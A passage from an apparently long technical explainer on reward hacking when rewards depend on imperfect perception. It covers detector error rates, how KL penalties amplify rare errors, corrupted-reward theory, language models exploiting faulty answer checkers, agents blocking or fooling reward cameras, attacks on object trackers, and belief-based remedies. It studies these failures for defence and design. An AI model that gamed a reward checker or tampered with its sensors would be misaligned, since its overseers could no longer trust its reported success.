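Prob-IRM updates its beliefs in the same way as IBU, so it has the same flaw. In an example from Parac and colleagues, an agent stays in one cell while the coffee sensor repeatedly outputs a probability of 0.65, and the agent's belief that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then 0.96. This belief limits the perceived reward at the office, so two wasted steps could raise the perceived reward by up to about 0.3 without changing the true reward. Parac and colleagues report that the flaw had little practical effect in their experiments. TDM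 would avoid the flaw, but it needs correct labels during training, and Prob-IRM is designed to work without them.

### From a detector's error rates to the chance of obeying a rule

A designer might want to know before building anything how often a given detector will cause a rule about a sequence to fail. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, calculate this for a fixed controller with no reward or training. They start from a confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each label for each true class. (Designers can also use known error rates to correct a noisy reward.)

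| Detector's label | Pedestrian present | Other object present | Nothing present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| Object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| Empty | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

In one example, a car drives along a road of 65 cells, and there may be a pedestrian on the sidewalk beside cell 57. The car must stop in cell 56 if there is a pedestrian and must never stop there otherwise. It can change its speed by at most 1 per step. At each step, the car gets a new label and follows the matching controller. "Pedestrian" makes it prepare to stop in cell 56, "object" makes it slow down to a speed of 1, and "empty" makes it speed up.

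For each position and speed of the car, the program looks up the move the controller would make for each label and gives that move the label's probability from the matrix. This produces a Markov chain, a model in which the car moves from state to state with fixed probabilities. The probability of a drive is the product of the probabilities of its moves, and the program adds up the probabilities of all drives that obey the rule.

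Suppose there is a pedestrian and the car starts at a speed of 10. Braking from that speed takes 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 cells, which is all the room the car has, so it can't afford a single step without braking. For the first nine steps, the label "object" is as good as "pedestrian", because both slow the car down. On the tenth, only "pedestrian" will do. The probability of stopping correctly is

(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 = 0.089,

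which the paper misprints as 0.895. A car with a top speed of 1 can stop in one step and needs only one correct label at the right moment, so its probability is 10/15, or 67 percent. The same detector thus gives very different results at different speeds.

Badithela and colleagues also varied the detector's precision and recall for pedestrians. When recall was higher and precision lower, the car was more likely to stop for a pedestrian but also more likely to stop unnecessarily, so no single setting was best for both parts of the rule.

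In *Pacti*, Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023) work backwards from the probability that the car obeys the pedestrian rule to how good the detector has to be. They require that probability to be at least 0.99(1 − 0.1d), where d is the distance to the crosswalk, from 1 to 10. For their controller, the detector then has to recognise pedestrians at a rate of at least 1.02 − 0.063d, and never less than 0.6. That is about 96 percent at a distance of 1 and 71 percent at 5.

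Multiplying the probabilities assumes that errors in different frames are independent, given what is really on the sidewalk. Real errors often persist across frames, for example when a pedestrian stands in shadow. If the detector gave the same label in every frame of a drive, the fast car would stop correctly whenever that label was "pedestrian", which is 67 percent of the time instead of 9 percent. For other rules, assuming independence overestimates the chance of success. If a car needed only one correct detection in ten frames, its chance of success would be 99.998 percent with independent errors, but 67 percent with the same label in every frame.

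## Why does optimisation find perception errors that random behaviour rarely meets?

The calculations for the pedestrian rule used a fixed controller, so they only had to find how often the car would encounter the detector's errors. A policy in training changes its behaviour in response to the rewards. If a detector makes the same error whenever a certain situation arises, and the error raises the reward, training makes the policy bring about that situation more often.

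### Random errors and situation-bound errors

Suppose the cup robot's reward program wrongly reports a cup in the bin after 1 percent of failed attempts. The error could be random, with every failed attempt having a 1 percent chance of a false report whatever the robot did. Or it could occur only when a cup stands just behind the bin and is visible to the camera above the rim, which might be how 1 percent of early failures end.

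A detector that gives false positives in 1 percent of early attempts may err at random, or it may err only in a particular situation, such as when a cup is behind the bin. A designer who checked a sample of those attempts would measure the same rate in both cases. If the errors are random, the robot can do nothing to get more of them. If they depend on the situation, the robot can put a cup behind the bin every time and raise the rate to 100 percent. Detector errors are mostly closer to the second kind. A trained detector normally gives the same output for the same image, so its errors look random mainly because positions, lighting and camera noise vary.

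Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, distinguish random from systematic errors in the automatic checking of answers used to train language models. A random error depends only on whether the answer is right, so its rate stays constant during training. A systematic error depends on what the answer contains, so its rate can change as the model learns to trigger or avoid it.

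Random errors leave the ranking of policies intact. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of such checkers, give the formula. Let r be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and let ρ₊ and ρ₋ be the false-positive and false-negative rates. The average perceived reward is then

ρ₊ + (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) r.

If the perception module mistakes 1 percent of failures for successes and 5 percent of successes for failures, a success earns 0.95 points on average and a failure earns 0.01. These errors reduce the gap from 1 to 0.94, but a policy that succeeds more often still earns more. This holds as long as the two error rates add up to less than 100 percent, although learning becomes slower.

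In practice, tolerance for wrong rewards varies between models. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers flipped the rewards for 40 percent of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9 percent without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30 percent, although the formula predicts only slower learning at that level.

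### Robots with faulty success checks

*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar on simulated robots. In the system, a planning model issues short commands such as "put the banana in the bowl", and a second model turns each command into movements. A success detector keeps checking whether the robot has carried out the command. When the detector reports success, the planner issues the next command. The team corrupted the detector's verdicts with a probability of 10, 30 or 50 percent, testing false positives and false negatives separately.

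Performance rose slightly at a 10 percent error rate. At higher rates, false positives hurt performance badly, probably because the planner moved on before the robot had finished. False negatives had a moderate effect.

The repeated checks help to explain the difference, because a later check can correct a false negative, whereas a single false positive ends the command. At an error rate of 30 percent, the detector would miss a completed command three times in a row only 2.7 percent of the time, but it would wrongly end an unfinished command within five checks 83 percent of the time.

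Like the calculations for the pedestrian rule, these figures assume independent errors. Hu and colleagues also added independent errors, but warn that a real detector's false negatives may persist and leave the robot stuck on a finished command for a long time. The study used the checks only to end commands, not to train a policy, so the robot could not learn to cause a false positive.

### What training does with a repeatable error

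Egashira and colleagues trained language models on arithmetic problems with faulty checkers, a setup in which they could control every error. Random errors at rates of 20 and 50 percent mostly just delayed learning. So did a checker that rejected correct answers in one format, because the model learned to use another. A robot might similarly learn to keep cups out of a shadow where the detector misses them.

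Repeatable false positives did more damage. In one test, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. After about 50 training steps, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the model gave. The model stopped improving because almost every answer earned the full reward.

In another test, the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start and still did most of the arithmetic properly, but its accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a correct checker. When the word was "python", the model wrote what looked like program code and made up the output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6 percent.

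The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. Some training runs collapsed even though the checker initially made very few false positives. Accepting wrong answers in an asymmetric range around the right one could cause a collapse, while a symmetric range let through more wrong answers but only stopped the improvement early. These experiments used language models, and a robot explores much more slowly, but the mechanism requires only that the policy can repeat whatever triggers the error.

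### Ten false successes in a thousand

Suppose the cup robot can leave the table in 1,000 final arrangements, 20 of which are real successes. The reward program has a recall of 95 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

| Final arrangements | Program pays 1 point | Program pays nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 20 real successes | 19 | 1 |
| 980 failures | about 10 | about 970 |

The program classifies 989 of the 1,000 arrangements correctly, and a robot that chose at random from all 1,000 would earn an undeserved point in only 1 percent of episodes. But training steers the robot towards the 29 arrangements that earn a point, and about a third of those are failures.

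Whether the agent uses real or false successes depends on the effort each takes. Suppose a real success takes 40 steps, a false one takes 10, and the discount factor γ is 0.97. The real success is worth 0.97⁴⁰, or 0.30 points, and the false one 0.97¹⁰, or 0.74. The best policy under the specified reward uses only false successes, and its true reward is zero.

Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1 percent would still leave about one false success among 1,000 arrangements, which is enough for optimisation to exploit if the robot can reach it easily. A real table also allows far more than 1,000 arrangements.

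Today's detectors for judging robots are less accurate than the one in this example. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of thirteen detectors built on vision-language models reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77 on FailBench, a test of judging robot manipulation. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes judged correctly and the share of failures judged correctly. If both shares were 77 percent, the program would reward 15 of the 20 real successes and 225 failures.

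### How a KL penalty reweights outcomes

Designers often start from a policy that already behaves reasonably and limit how far training can move it. They subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the new policy π departs from the starting policy π₀. Training then looks for the π with the highest value of

E[r(x)] − β Σₓ π(x) log(π(x) / π₀(x)).

Here x is a complete execution of the task, r(x) is its perceived reward, and the sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies. A larger β makes the penalty stronger. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analyse this objective for language models. Without the penalty, the best policy produces only the outputs with the highest reward. With it, the best policy is

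π\*(x) = π₀(x) e^(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training thus multiplies the frequency of each execution by the exponential of its reward divided by β, and then rescales.

To derive this, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(x) = β log(π\*(x)/π₀(x)) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective cancels π₀ and leaves

β log Z − β Σₓ π(x) log(π(x) / π\*(x)).

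The first term is the same for every policy. The sum is the KL divergence between π and π\*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. The objective is therefore highest when π equals π\*.

Suppose a robot has to pick up one particular cup. At the start, 20 percent of its executions succeed, 15 percent are wrong-object failures, in which it picks up a different cup, and 65 percent end some other way. A learned reward model scores them 0.65, 0.60 and 0.10. With β = 0.25, the new weights are

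- success: 0.20 × e^2.6 = 2.69
- wrong object: 0.15 × e^2.4 = 1.65
- other: 0.65 × e^0.4 = 0.97

Dividing each by their total, 5.32, gives 51, 31 and 18 percent. The next table repeats the calculation for other values of β.

| Outcome | Start | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.15 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 20% | 28% | 51% | 62% | 78% | 99.5% |
| Wrong object | 15% | 20% | 31% | 33% | 22% | 0.5% |
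| Other | 65% | 52% | 18% | 5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Successes and wrong-object failures both become more frequent at first because they replace executions that score only 0.10, even though the reward model scores successes higher than wrong-object failures. When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more frequent if its reward is above the starting average, here 0.285. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule on robots. Wrong-object failures decline only once the low-scoring executions have nearly disappeared and successes are the main alternative.

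A small change in the scores reverses the end result. If successes scored 0.60 and wrong-object failures scored 0.65, the success rate at β = 0.25 would still double to 42 percent, and someone watching only the success rate would conclude that training was going well. At β = 0.01, however, 99 percent of executions would be wrong-object failures.

The example simplifies by giving every execution of one type the same score, and real training only approximates the best policy. But the formula shows how training can make a very rare error common. Suppose an error occurs in one of every 10,000 executions, and executions with the error score 1 point while all others score 0. Under the best policy, the error's frequency rises to about 0.5 percent at β = 0.25 and above 99.9 percent at β = 0.05. A policy that always makes the error receives a penalty of β × log(10,000), which is 2.3 points at β =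 0.25 and 0.46 points at β = 0.05. Only the penalty at β = 0.05 is smaller than the 1 point the policy scores.

### What theory can guarantee

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) ask how well any agent can do when it sees only the perceived reward. They assume a finite number of states, rewards between 0 and 1, and a corruption function that turns the true reward in each state into the perceived one. They measure regret, which is how much less true reward a policy earns than the best policy for the same world.

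"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with one in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes to keep the perceived rewards identical. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both, and whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. Likewise, the cup robot can't tell from perceived reward alone whether it should put cups in or behind the bin.

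The second theorem adds conditions that ought to make the problem easier:

- The designers have made some states safe from corruption, and at most q of the remaining n risky states give a wrong reward.
- The agent can get from any state to any other and can stay wherever it likes.
- High true rewards are common, with at least half of the risky states worth 0.5 or more, for example.

Even then, for any q of at least 2, there are sets of possible worlds in which an agent that maximises perceived reward has a long-run worst-case regret of 1 − 1/n per step. With 100 risky states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1. An agent that treats perceived reward only as evidence about true reward does equally badly if its initial beliefs lead it to prefer a single state once it has explored them all. Both agents settle in the state that looks best, and that state is corrupt in one of the worlds that fit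 their observations.

The theorem proves that such sets of worlds exist, but a given robot may not face one. It assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in and that each state's corruption never changes.

In a demonstration by Everitt and colleagues, an agent moved around a grid of 25 tiles. One tile had a true reward of 0.9, another had a perceived reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, and the rest were worth 0.1. An agent that spent equal time on every tile would average a true reward of about 0.13. Q-learning, a standard training algorithm, got stuck on the faulty tile. After a million steps, it averaged a perceived reward of 0.92 but a true reward of only 0.009.

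Developers usually measure a learned reward model's average error on a set of examples. Luo and colleagues cite a result by Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) that a low average error does not guarantee low regret after optimisation. In the example of the thousand arrangements, if the test examples cover all the arrangements evenly, the average error is 11 in 1,000, or 0.011. But if effort doesn't count, the policy that uses only false successes has a regret of 1, the highest possible.

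A simple bound shows when a low average error does help. If a policy visits no situation more than k times as often as it appears in the test examples, the policy's average error is at most k times the test error. A policy that always produces the same arrangement has a k of 1,000, so with a test error of 0.011 the bound is 11, which is too large to be informative for a reward between 0 and 1. If k were limited to 5, the bound would be 0.055. A useful guarantee therefore needs either a limit on k or a test error that is small compared with the frequency, in the test examples, of the rarest situation the policy might seek out.

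### Attackers search for the same errors

An outside attacker can also search for a perception module's errors. Security researchers have studied this with the kind of trackers used in self-driving cars.

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, pointed out that trackers are built to tolerate brief detection errors. They calculated that an attack aimed only at the detector would have to succeed more than 98 percent of the time to affect the tracker's output. When they chose the errors for their effect on the tracker, two or three frames were enough on average, though so few random errors would rarely have had the same effect.

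Wang, Man and colleagues (2025), in *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory*, note that the 2019 attack worked only on digital recordings with a single tracked object. Their method uses movement, without altering the images, to make the tracker pass one object's identity number to another. In simulation, it succeeded every time against a simple tracker whose workings they knew, and up to 93 percent of the time against five newer ones. Simpler movements that a person can perform worked up to 45 percent of the time in real-world tests.

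This is the closest parallel to a policy in training, because a robot also controls how objects move and usually can't edit the camera's images. If the robot earned points for having cup-22 in the bin, it could learn movements that make the perception module identify another cup as cup-22.

Trackers remain vulnerable to attacks on their input images. In *Adversarial Tracking*, Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026) disturbed only the detector's input images, over 300 consecutive simulated frames. With one detector, the HOTA scores of four common trackers fell from 53–56 to 15–17, and with its successor they fell to 25–27. Both detectors are several years old, so the size of the effect may differ with current ones. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) extends such attacks to newer trackers that carry a description of each object from frame to frame.

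None of these attacks involved a reward. Some attackers also have advantages that a policy lacks, such as access to the detector's internal calculations. A policy has to find the detector's mistakes by trial and error, though it may get millions of trials.

### When the policy leaves an error alone

Training can't reinforce an error that the policy never encounters. If an error appears in one of every 10,000 episodes, the chance of encountering it is about 10 percent in 1,000 episodes and 99.995 percent in 100,000. Between those two counts, luck can decide whether a run finds the error. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly because the model learned to give empty answers, which its judge accepted. The runs differed only in their random seeds. One training run that reveals no such error is therefore weak evidence that the reward has none.

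Other errors occur only in situations the policy can't bring about. A program might accept a cup floating above the bin, but no robot can leave one there. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026), an audit of the success checks in simulated robot tasks, counts a flaw only if the robot or a scripted expert can produce the situation, or if an object can come to rest in it. Errors can also depend on conditions the policy doesn't control, such as the weather outside the window. Gupta and Joshi conclude that such errors either gradually reduce accuracy or have a limited effect. In one case, incomplete software tests raised the training reward by more than 8 points, while accuracy on new problems hardly changed.

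Exploiting an error can also earn less than doing the task properly. If the false success in the earlier example took 60 steps instead of 10, it would be worth 0.16 points, less than the 0.30 for putting the cup in the bin. Optimisation is less likely to exploit unreliable errors, too. When Egashira and colleagues had the checker reward a trigger word only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

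Whether exploiting a perception error yields more reward than doing the task depends on how good the policy already is at the task. Suppose the error triggers the reward in half of attempts, and exploiting it takes as long as doing the task. Exploiting it then yields less reward than doing the task for a robot that succeeds in 80 percent of its attempts, but ten times as much for one that succeeds in 5 percent.

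## Can an agent gain reward by changing what its sensors show?

A robot can earn a point for a cup standing behind the bin because the detector mistakes it for a cup inside. A better detector might judge the same picture correctly. The robot can also change the picture itself by covering the lens, putting its arm in the line of sight or changing how an object looks. If it tapes a photograph of a full bin over the lens, no detector can tell from that camera what is in the real bin.

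Neither kind of behaviour requires an intention to deceive. An arm that moves at random will sometimes block a camera, and if high rewards follow, training makes that action more frequent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the theory of reinforcement learning places the reward mechanism outside the agent's environment, although the computer that stores the rewards is inside it. A reward camera within reach of the robot's arm is also inside the environment.

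### When the picture is right and the judge is wrong

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm using a vision-language model as a learned reward model that evaluated camera images. One task was to pick up a nut and fit it in place. The model often signaled success too early, for example while the arm was still picking up the nut. The perceived reward rose during training, but in five runs the arm never completed the task. It had drifted into situations that the model misclassified, without interfering with the camera.

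Something similar has happened on physical hardware, though without a camera. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected machine behaviour, retells an experiment by Bird and Layzell (2002). They had an evolutionary algorithm rewire a real circuit until it produced a steady signal. The scoring program sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds, and some circuits scored well by amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, which were stable for that long.

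### Blocking the view

In the best-known case of a robot blocking the view, Christiano and colleagues (2017) trained a reward model on human judgements. As Dharna and colleagues describe it, a person repeatedly compared two video clips of a simulated gripper and chose the one in which it came closer to grasping an object. The clips showed the scene from a single viewpoint, and the policy learned to put the gripper between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. Nobody had designed the task to produce this behaviour, and the team stopped it by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

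A robot may place its gripper in front of an object by mistake, even when the reward is not at fault. When Hu and colleagues had simulated arms pick up a block, one of the less successful policies often placed the gripper in front of the block, where it looked like a reasonable grasp from the camera's angle. The reward depended on the block's real position, so the policy gained no reward from the misleading view and had probably misjudged the depth. Researchers have to compare the perceived reward with the true one to find out whether a robot is exploiting a camera.

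Hertweck, Riedmiller and colleagues (2020), in *Simple Sensor Intentions for Exploration*, rewarded a simulated arm for moving a patch of colour. The task was to lift a coloured block, and the reward for lifting it depended on a touch sensor and the gripper's height. A robot acting at random would almost never earn that reward, so the team added practice rewards. A program picked out the pixels that matched the block's colour, calculated their average position z along one side of the image, and paid

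r = α(zₜ − zₜ₋₁) / (z_max − z_min),

where α is 1 or −1, depending on the direction in which the robot should move the colour.

The robot could change this average without touching the block. Suppose z runs from 0 to 100, the block is at 20, and a background patch of the same size and colour is at 80, so the average is 50. If the arm hides the block, the average rises to 80, which earns the robot 0.3 points. When the arm moves away, the average falls back to 50 and the robot loses 0.3 points. Apart from discounting, waving the arm earns nothing overall. In a version without the negative rewards, each wave would earn another 0.3 points. When Hertweck and colleagues tried such a version, the robot learned to move its gripper back and forth in front of the camera, hiding and revealing the block.

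The negative rewards make repeated waving pointless, but the robot can still gain by hiding pixels once and leaving its arm in place. When the team made enough of the background the same colour as the block, the robot no longer learned to handle the block. Instead, it moved the average by hiding pixels. Both exploits occurred in simulation and affected only the practice rewards. The team also trained a physical arm, using practice rewards that combined input from two cameras. The arm learned to lift the block in about six days, and the team reported no such exploits.

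An agent can also change how an object looks. In the game NetHack, one task is to find a character called the Oracle several levels down in a dungeon, and the program rewards the agent when a nearby character looks like the Oracle. *Motif* (2023) describes an agent that almost never went past the first level. It survived there for thousands of turns until it met a monster called a yellow mold, which it killed and ate. Eating it made the agent hallucinate, and a hallucinating player sees monsters as other characters. The agent then stayed near a monster without attacking it until the monster looked like the Oracle.

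The agent got the reward in about 30 percent of episodes. The trick was another accident. The agent had received an extra reward for game messages that a language model rated as promising, and an agent trained on the game's own reward never found the trick. When the researchers slightly reworded the language model's prompt, the agent learned to go down into the dungeon and look for the real Oracle.

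### Worlds built to show the problem

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a simulated garden in which an agent can easily interfere with a sensor. The agent waters tomatoes by walking onto their squares and earns reward for each tomato that looks watered. Each tomato has a 3 percent chance of drying out at every step. One square holds a bucket, and while the agent stands there with the bucket over its head, every tomato looks watered. If all the tomatoes were wet when it put the bucket on, only about 5 percent would still be wet after 100 steps (0.97¹⁰⁰), but the perceived reward would stay at its maximum.

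Leike and colleagues ask how the agent could know that the bucket isn't a clever solution, such as a switch for a sprinkler, since the perceived reward would be the same. They trained two standard algorithms on this world and similar ones. Both learned to earn the visible reward but did poorly on the hidden scores that measured what the designers wanted.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses a grid called Camera Dropbox, with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so the episode ends when the camera sees a box go in. The agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. It gains by causing a false negative, since a correct report would have ended the episode. The extra point outweighs the added step penalties if blocking the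 camera and pushing in the second box add fewer than 100 steps.

An agent trained on the sum of all its future rewards learned to block the camera, but an agent trained with MONA didn't. MONA counts only the immediate reward and an overseer's estimate of how useful each action will be later. Blocking the camera brings no immediate reward, and the overseer gave it no credit for later usefulness. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA can't prevent a trick that takes a single step. An agent standing next to the bucket in the tomato garden would be one step from the maximum reward, and only the overseer's disapproval could deter it.

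*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) simulates failing sensors on moving robots. A four-legged robot gets a false bonus when it moves forward and hits the ground hard, which imitates an overloaded motion sensor. A runner shaped like half a cheetah gets one when it runs fast with its front end close to the ground, as if an optical speed sensor had failed. Robots trained with a standard algorithm pursued these bonuses at the expense of the intended movement. Like the tomato garden and Camera Dropbox, these environments show that ordinary training produces agents that exploit a sensor when they can, but not how often a real robot would get the chance.

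### Tampering with the input

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) calls this behaviour RF-input tampering, where RF stands for "reward function". The agent leaves the reward program alone but alters the information that reaches it, by changing the relationship between the observations and the features of the world that matter for the task beyond the range the designer intended. An agent that visits states where the reward is too high, without changing this relationship, is gaming the reward but not tampering with its input.

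The intended range matters because robots constantly change what they see. The robot in *Find the Fruit* (2025) is meant to change its view, since it earns reward for moving parts of a plant so that more of a hidden fruit becomes visible. The definition also has to mention the task, because a camera with a photograph taped over its lens is physically unchanged and still shows whatever is in front of it.

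In the main example, an agent on a grid can push rocks and diamonds by walking into them, and the designer wants the diamond in a goal area. The agent sees only four squares at a time, and the reward program counts the diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. One square adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, and another adds a fake rock. The fakes stay in view as the agent moves, and trying to add a fifth removes them all. The agent earns the highest perceived reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area, without moving the real diamond.

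The extreme version is the delusion box, which Ring and Orseau described in 2011. An agent builds a device around itself that controls everything its sensors receive, and shows itself whatever earns the most reward. An agent that uses the same camera as the reward program has some reason not to do this, because it would lose information it needs for other purposes. But many robots have their own cameras, separate from the one the reward program uses. As Everitt and colleagues note, such an agent loses no information by blocking the reward program's camera.

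### Rewarding the whole history

One theoretical remedy is a history-based reward, which depends on everything the agent has seen and done. In the diamond example, the program could reward only the quickest route for delivering the real diamond, in which the agent moves up a square, pushes the diamond to the right and stays put once the diamond is in the goal area. Visiting the fake-diamond square would bring no reward. Everitt and colleagues show that such a reward exists whenever some policy without random choices reliably does the task. They admit that this version is impractical, because a designer who knew the right actions could program them directly.

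A useful version would have to determine from the history whether the task is done, regardless of how the agent did it. For the cup robot, the program might ignore any picture taken after the gripper went near the lens and use the last clear view. Some robot systems already do something related. *ROLL* (2020) describes a network with memory, trained to keep the reward usable while something hides the object. The robot in *QT-Opt* (2018) moves its arm out of the camera's view before the program takes a picture to check the grasp. These designs handle an arm that briefly blocks the view, but they would not help if the lens stayed covered.

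### Rewarding a belief

Bill Hibbard proposed the other remedy, a belief-based reward, in 2012. An agent that plans ahead needs a model that predicts future observations from past observations and actions. The agent's belief is the summary this model keeps of what it has inferred so far. The reward program uses this belief instead of the picture, so the picture affects the reward only by serving as evidence.

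Suppose a robot earns one point if a cup is in the bin. It can try to put the cup in, which leaves the cup in the bin 80 percent of the time, or it can tape a photograph of a bin with a cup in it over the camera lens, which doesn't move the cup. There is a 10 percent chance that somebody has already put the cup in the bin.

| Action | Cup really in the bin | Picture shows a cup in the bin | Average reward from the picture | Average reward from the belief |
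|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try to put the cup in | 80% | 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Tape the photograph over the lens | 10% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule. Let p be the probability that the cup is in the bin, given the robot's action but before it looks. Let q be the probability that the picture shows a cup in the bin when there isn't one. If the picture always shows a cup that really is there, then after seeing one the robot's belief is

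p / (p + (1 − p)q).

With a clear lens, q is 0, so seeing the cup raises the belief to 1. With the photograph in place, q is 1, so the formula gives p. The robot's model predicts the same picture whether or not the cup is there, so the picture is no evidence of the cup. Taping it up therefore earns the robot 0.10 points, the same as doing nothing.

If an agent updates its belief correctly, the average of that belief over everything its sensors might show equals its belief before it looked. Nothing the robot does with its camera, with or without the photograph, can raise this average, so it has to move the cup to increase the reward it expects.

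This works if the reward is proportional to the belief. Suppose the program instead gives a full point whenever the belief is above 50 percent, and the robot is 60 percent sure that the cup is in the bin. With the lens covered, it stays 60 percent sure and gets 1 point. If it looked, it would get the point only 60 percent of the time, so this rule rewards it for not looking. With a threshold of 95 percent, it could gain at most 0.05 points by not looking, and a robot less than 95 percent sure would have a reason to look. Everitt and colleagues similarly suggest giving reward only when it is clear that the agent has completed the task.

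### If the agent's model of the camera is wrong

In the example, the robot's model correctly predicts that the photograph will show a cup every time. The table shows the robot's belief after it tapes up the photograph if the model instead uses a lower value of q.

| Model's probability that the picture shows a cup when the bin is empty | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the cup is in the bin | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.92 |

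If the covered camera were modeled as 99 percent reliable, the photograph would be worth 0.92 points, more than the 0.80 for trying to put the cup in.

The agent therefore has to learn how its actions affect its sensors. In the diamond example, it can learn this by removing the fakes and looking again. A model that tracks the real diamond then predicts the next view better than one that doesn't. If the fakes were permanent, later pictures would contain no information about what the fakes covered, and training the model to predict pictures would not teach it to track the diamond. Everitt and colleagues state the condition that observations must sometimes reveal progress on the task.

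Opryshko and colleagues tested a related method in which the agent uses its current reward estimates to decide which experiences to learn from. When an experience brings a surprising reward, the program trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the experience and one without. It then uses the agent's existing estimates to score how each copy would behave, and discards the experience if the copy trained on it scores lower. In the tomato garden, this kept the agent away from the bucket only when the researchers supplied a model that tracked the real tomatoes. They compare an agent with such a model to a person in virtual reality who still knows where they are standing. In a simpler world with a movable box, a model the agent had learned worked as well as an exact one.

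### If training changes the belief

A belief-based reward also fails if training adjusts the belief to increase the reward. If one neural network contains both the policy and the belief, and training adjusts the whole network to increase reward, the network may simply become more confident that the cup is in the bin. The designer can avoid this by training the predictive model only on the accuracy of its predictions. Everitt and colleagues add that the agent should plan as if its current model will stay in use. It then has no incentive to influence later versions of the model, as long as the reward program is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. An agent that takes future versions into account might gain by blocking improvements to the model.

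Opryshko and colleagues observed this error in their agent's estimates. In one variant, the program compared the agent's behaviour before and after each small learning step, instead of looking further ahead. This didn't reliably prevent the exploit, because the agent's estimates already favoured the exploit by the time its behaviour changed. In another variant, they removed the comparison and froze the reward model after its initial training. In five of seven tasks, the agent did as well as one trained on the true reward, but the method failed where the frozen model contained errors.

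A policy can also exploit a model without changing it. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment in which Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a policy to play the video game Doom entirely inside a neural network's imitation of the game. The policy learned to move in ways that kept the imitation monsters from ever shooting, and fireballs that had begun to form disappeared. These moves do not work in the real game. The researchers explained that the policy had access to the network's internal state and could learn to manipulate it. A belief-based reward creates a similar opportunity because it rewards the policy for the contents of a learned model. Real observations, which the Doom policy never received during training, would correct some of the model's errors but not all of them. The mining robot, for example, dug repeatedly in one cell to raise a faulty belief.

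### Finding the diamond in the model

The reward program also has to find the part of the belief that concerns the diamond. This is easy if the belief is a list of anchors, since the program can look up the record for cup-22, but a neural network's belief is a long list of unlabelled numbers. Everitt and colleagues describe two models that are both 90 percent confident that the world is in the first of two states. One stores this as (0.9, 0.1) and the other as (0.1, 0.9). If further training turned the first model into the second, the same reward program would encourage the opposite behaviour.

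Keeping the model fixed would prevent the switch, but the program could still misinterpret some beliefs, and the policy could learn to produce those beliefs. A designer might train another network to interpret the numbers, but that network would be a second detector, with the agent's internal state as input instead of pixels. It would also make errors, and training would likewise push the policy to exploit them.

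### Is it a practical remedy?

The best argument for belief-based rewards is that they remove the reason to interfere with the camera. Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward system will work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. But a more capable agent would probably have a better model of its own camera, so under a belief-based reward, covering the lens should become less attractive as agents improve. A simple version is already feasible, because the belief records in Mininger and Laird's system keep an object's position while the robot's arm hides it, and a program can read them directly. If the reward for moving an object had used such records instead of the visible pixels, Hertweck and colleagues' robot would have received no reward for hiding the block.

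However, Everitt and colleagues ran no experiments and left practical algorithms to later work. In the closest test so far, the tomato garden, the researchers had to give the agent a correct model. A robot that could work out what was behind a covered lens would already have solved much of the perception problem that made its reward unreliable. The remedy also doesn't help much with drift, because if the model hasn't learned that a half-hidden vase can look like a cup, the agent's belief will be as wrong as the detection.

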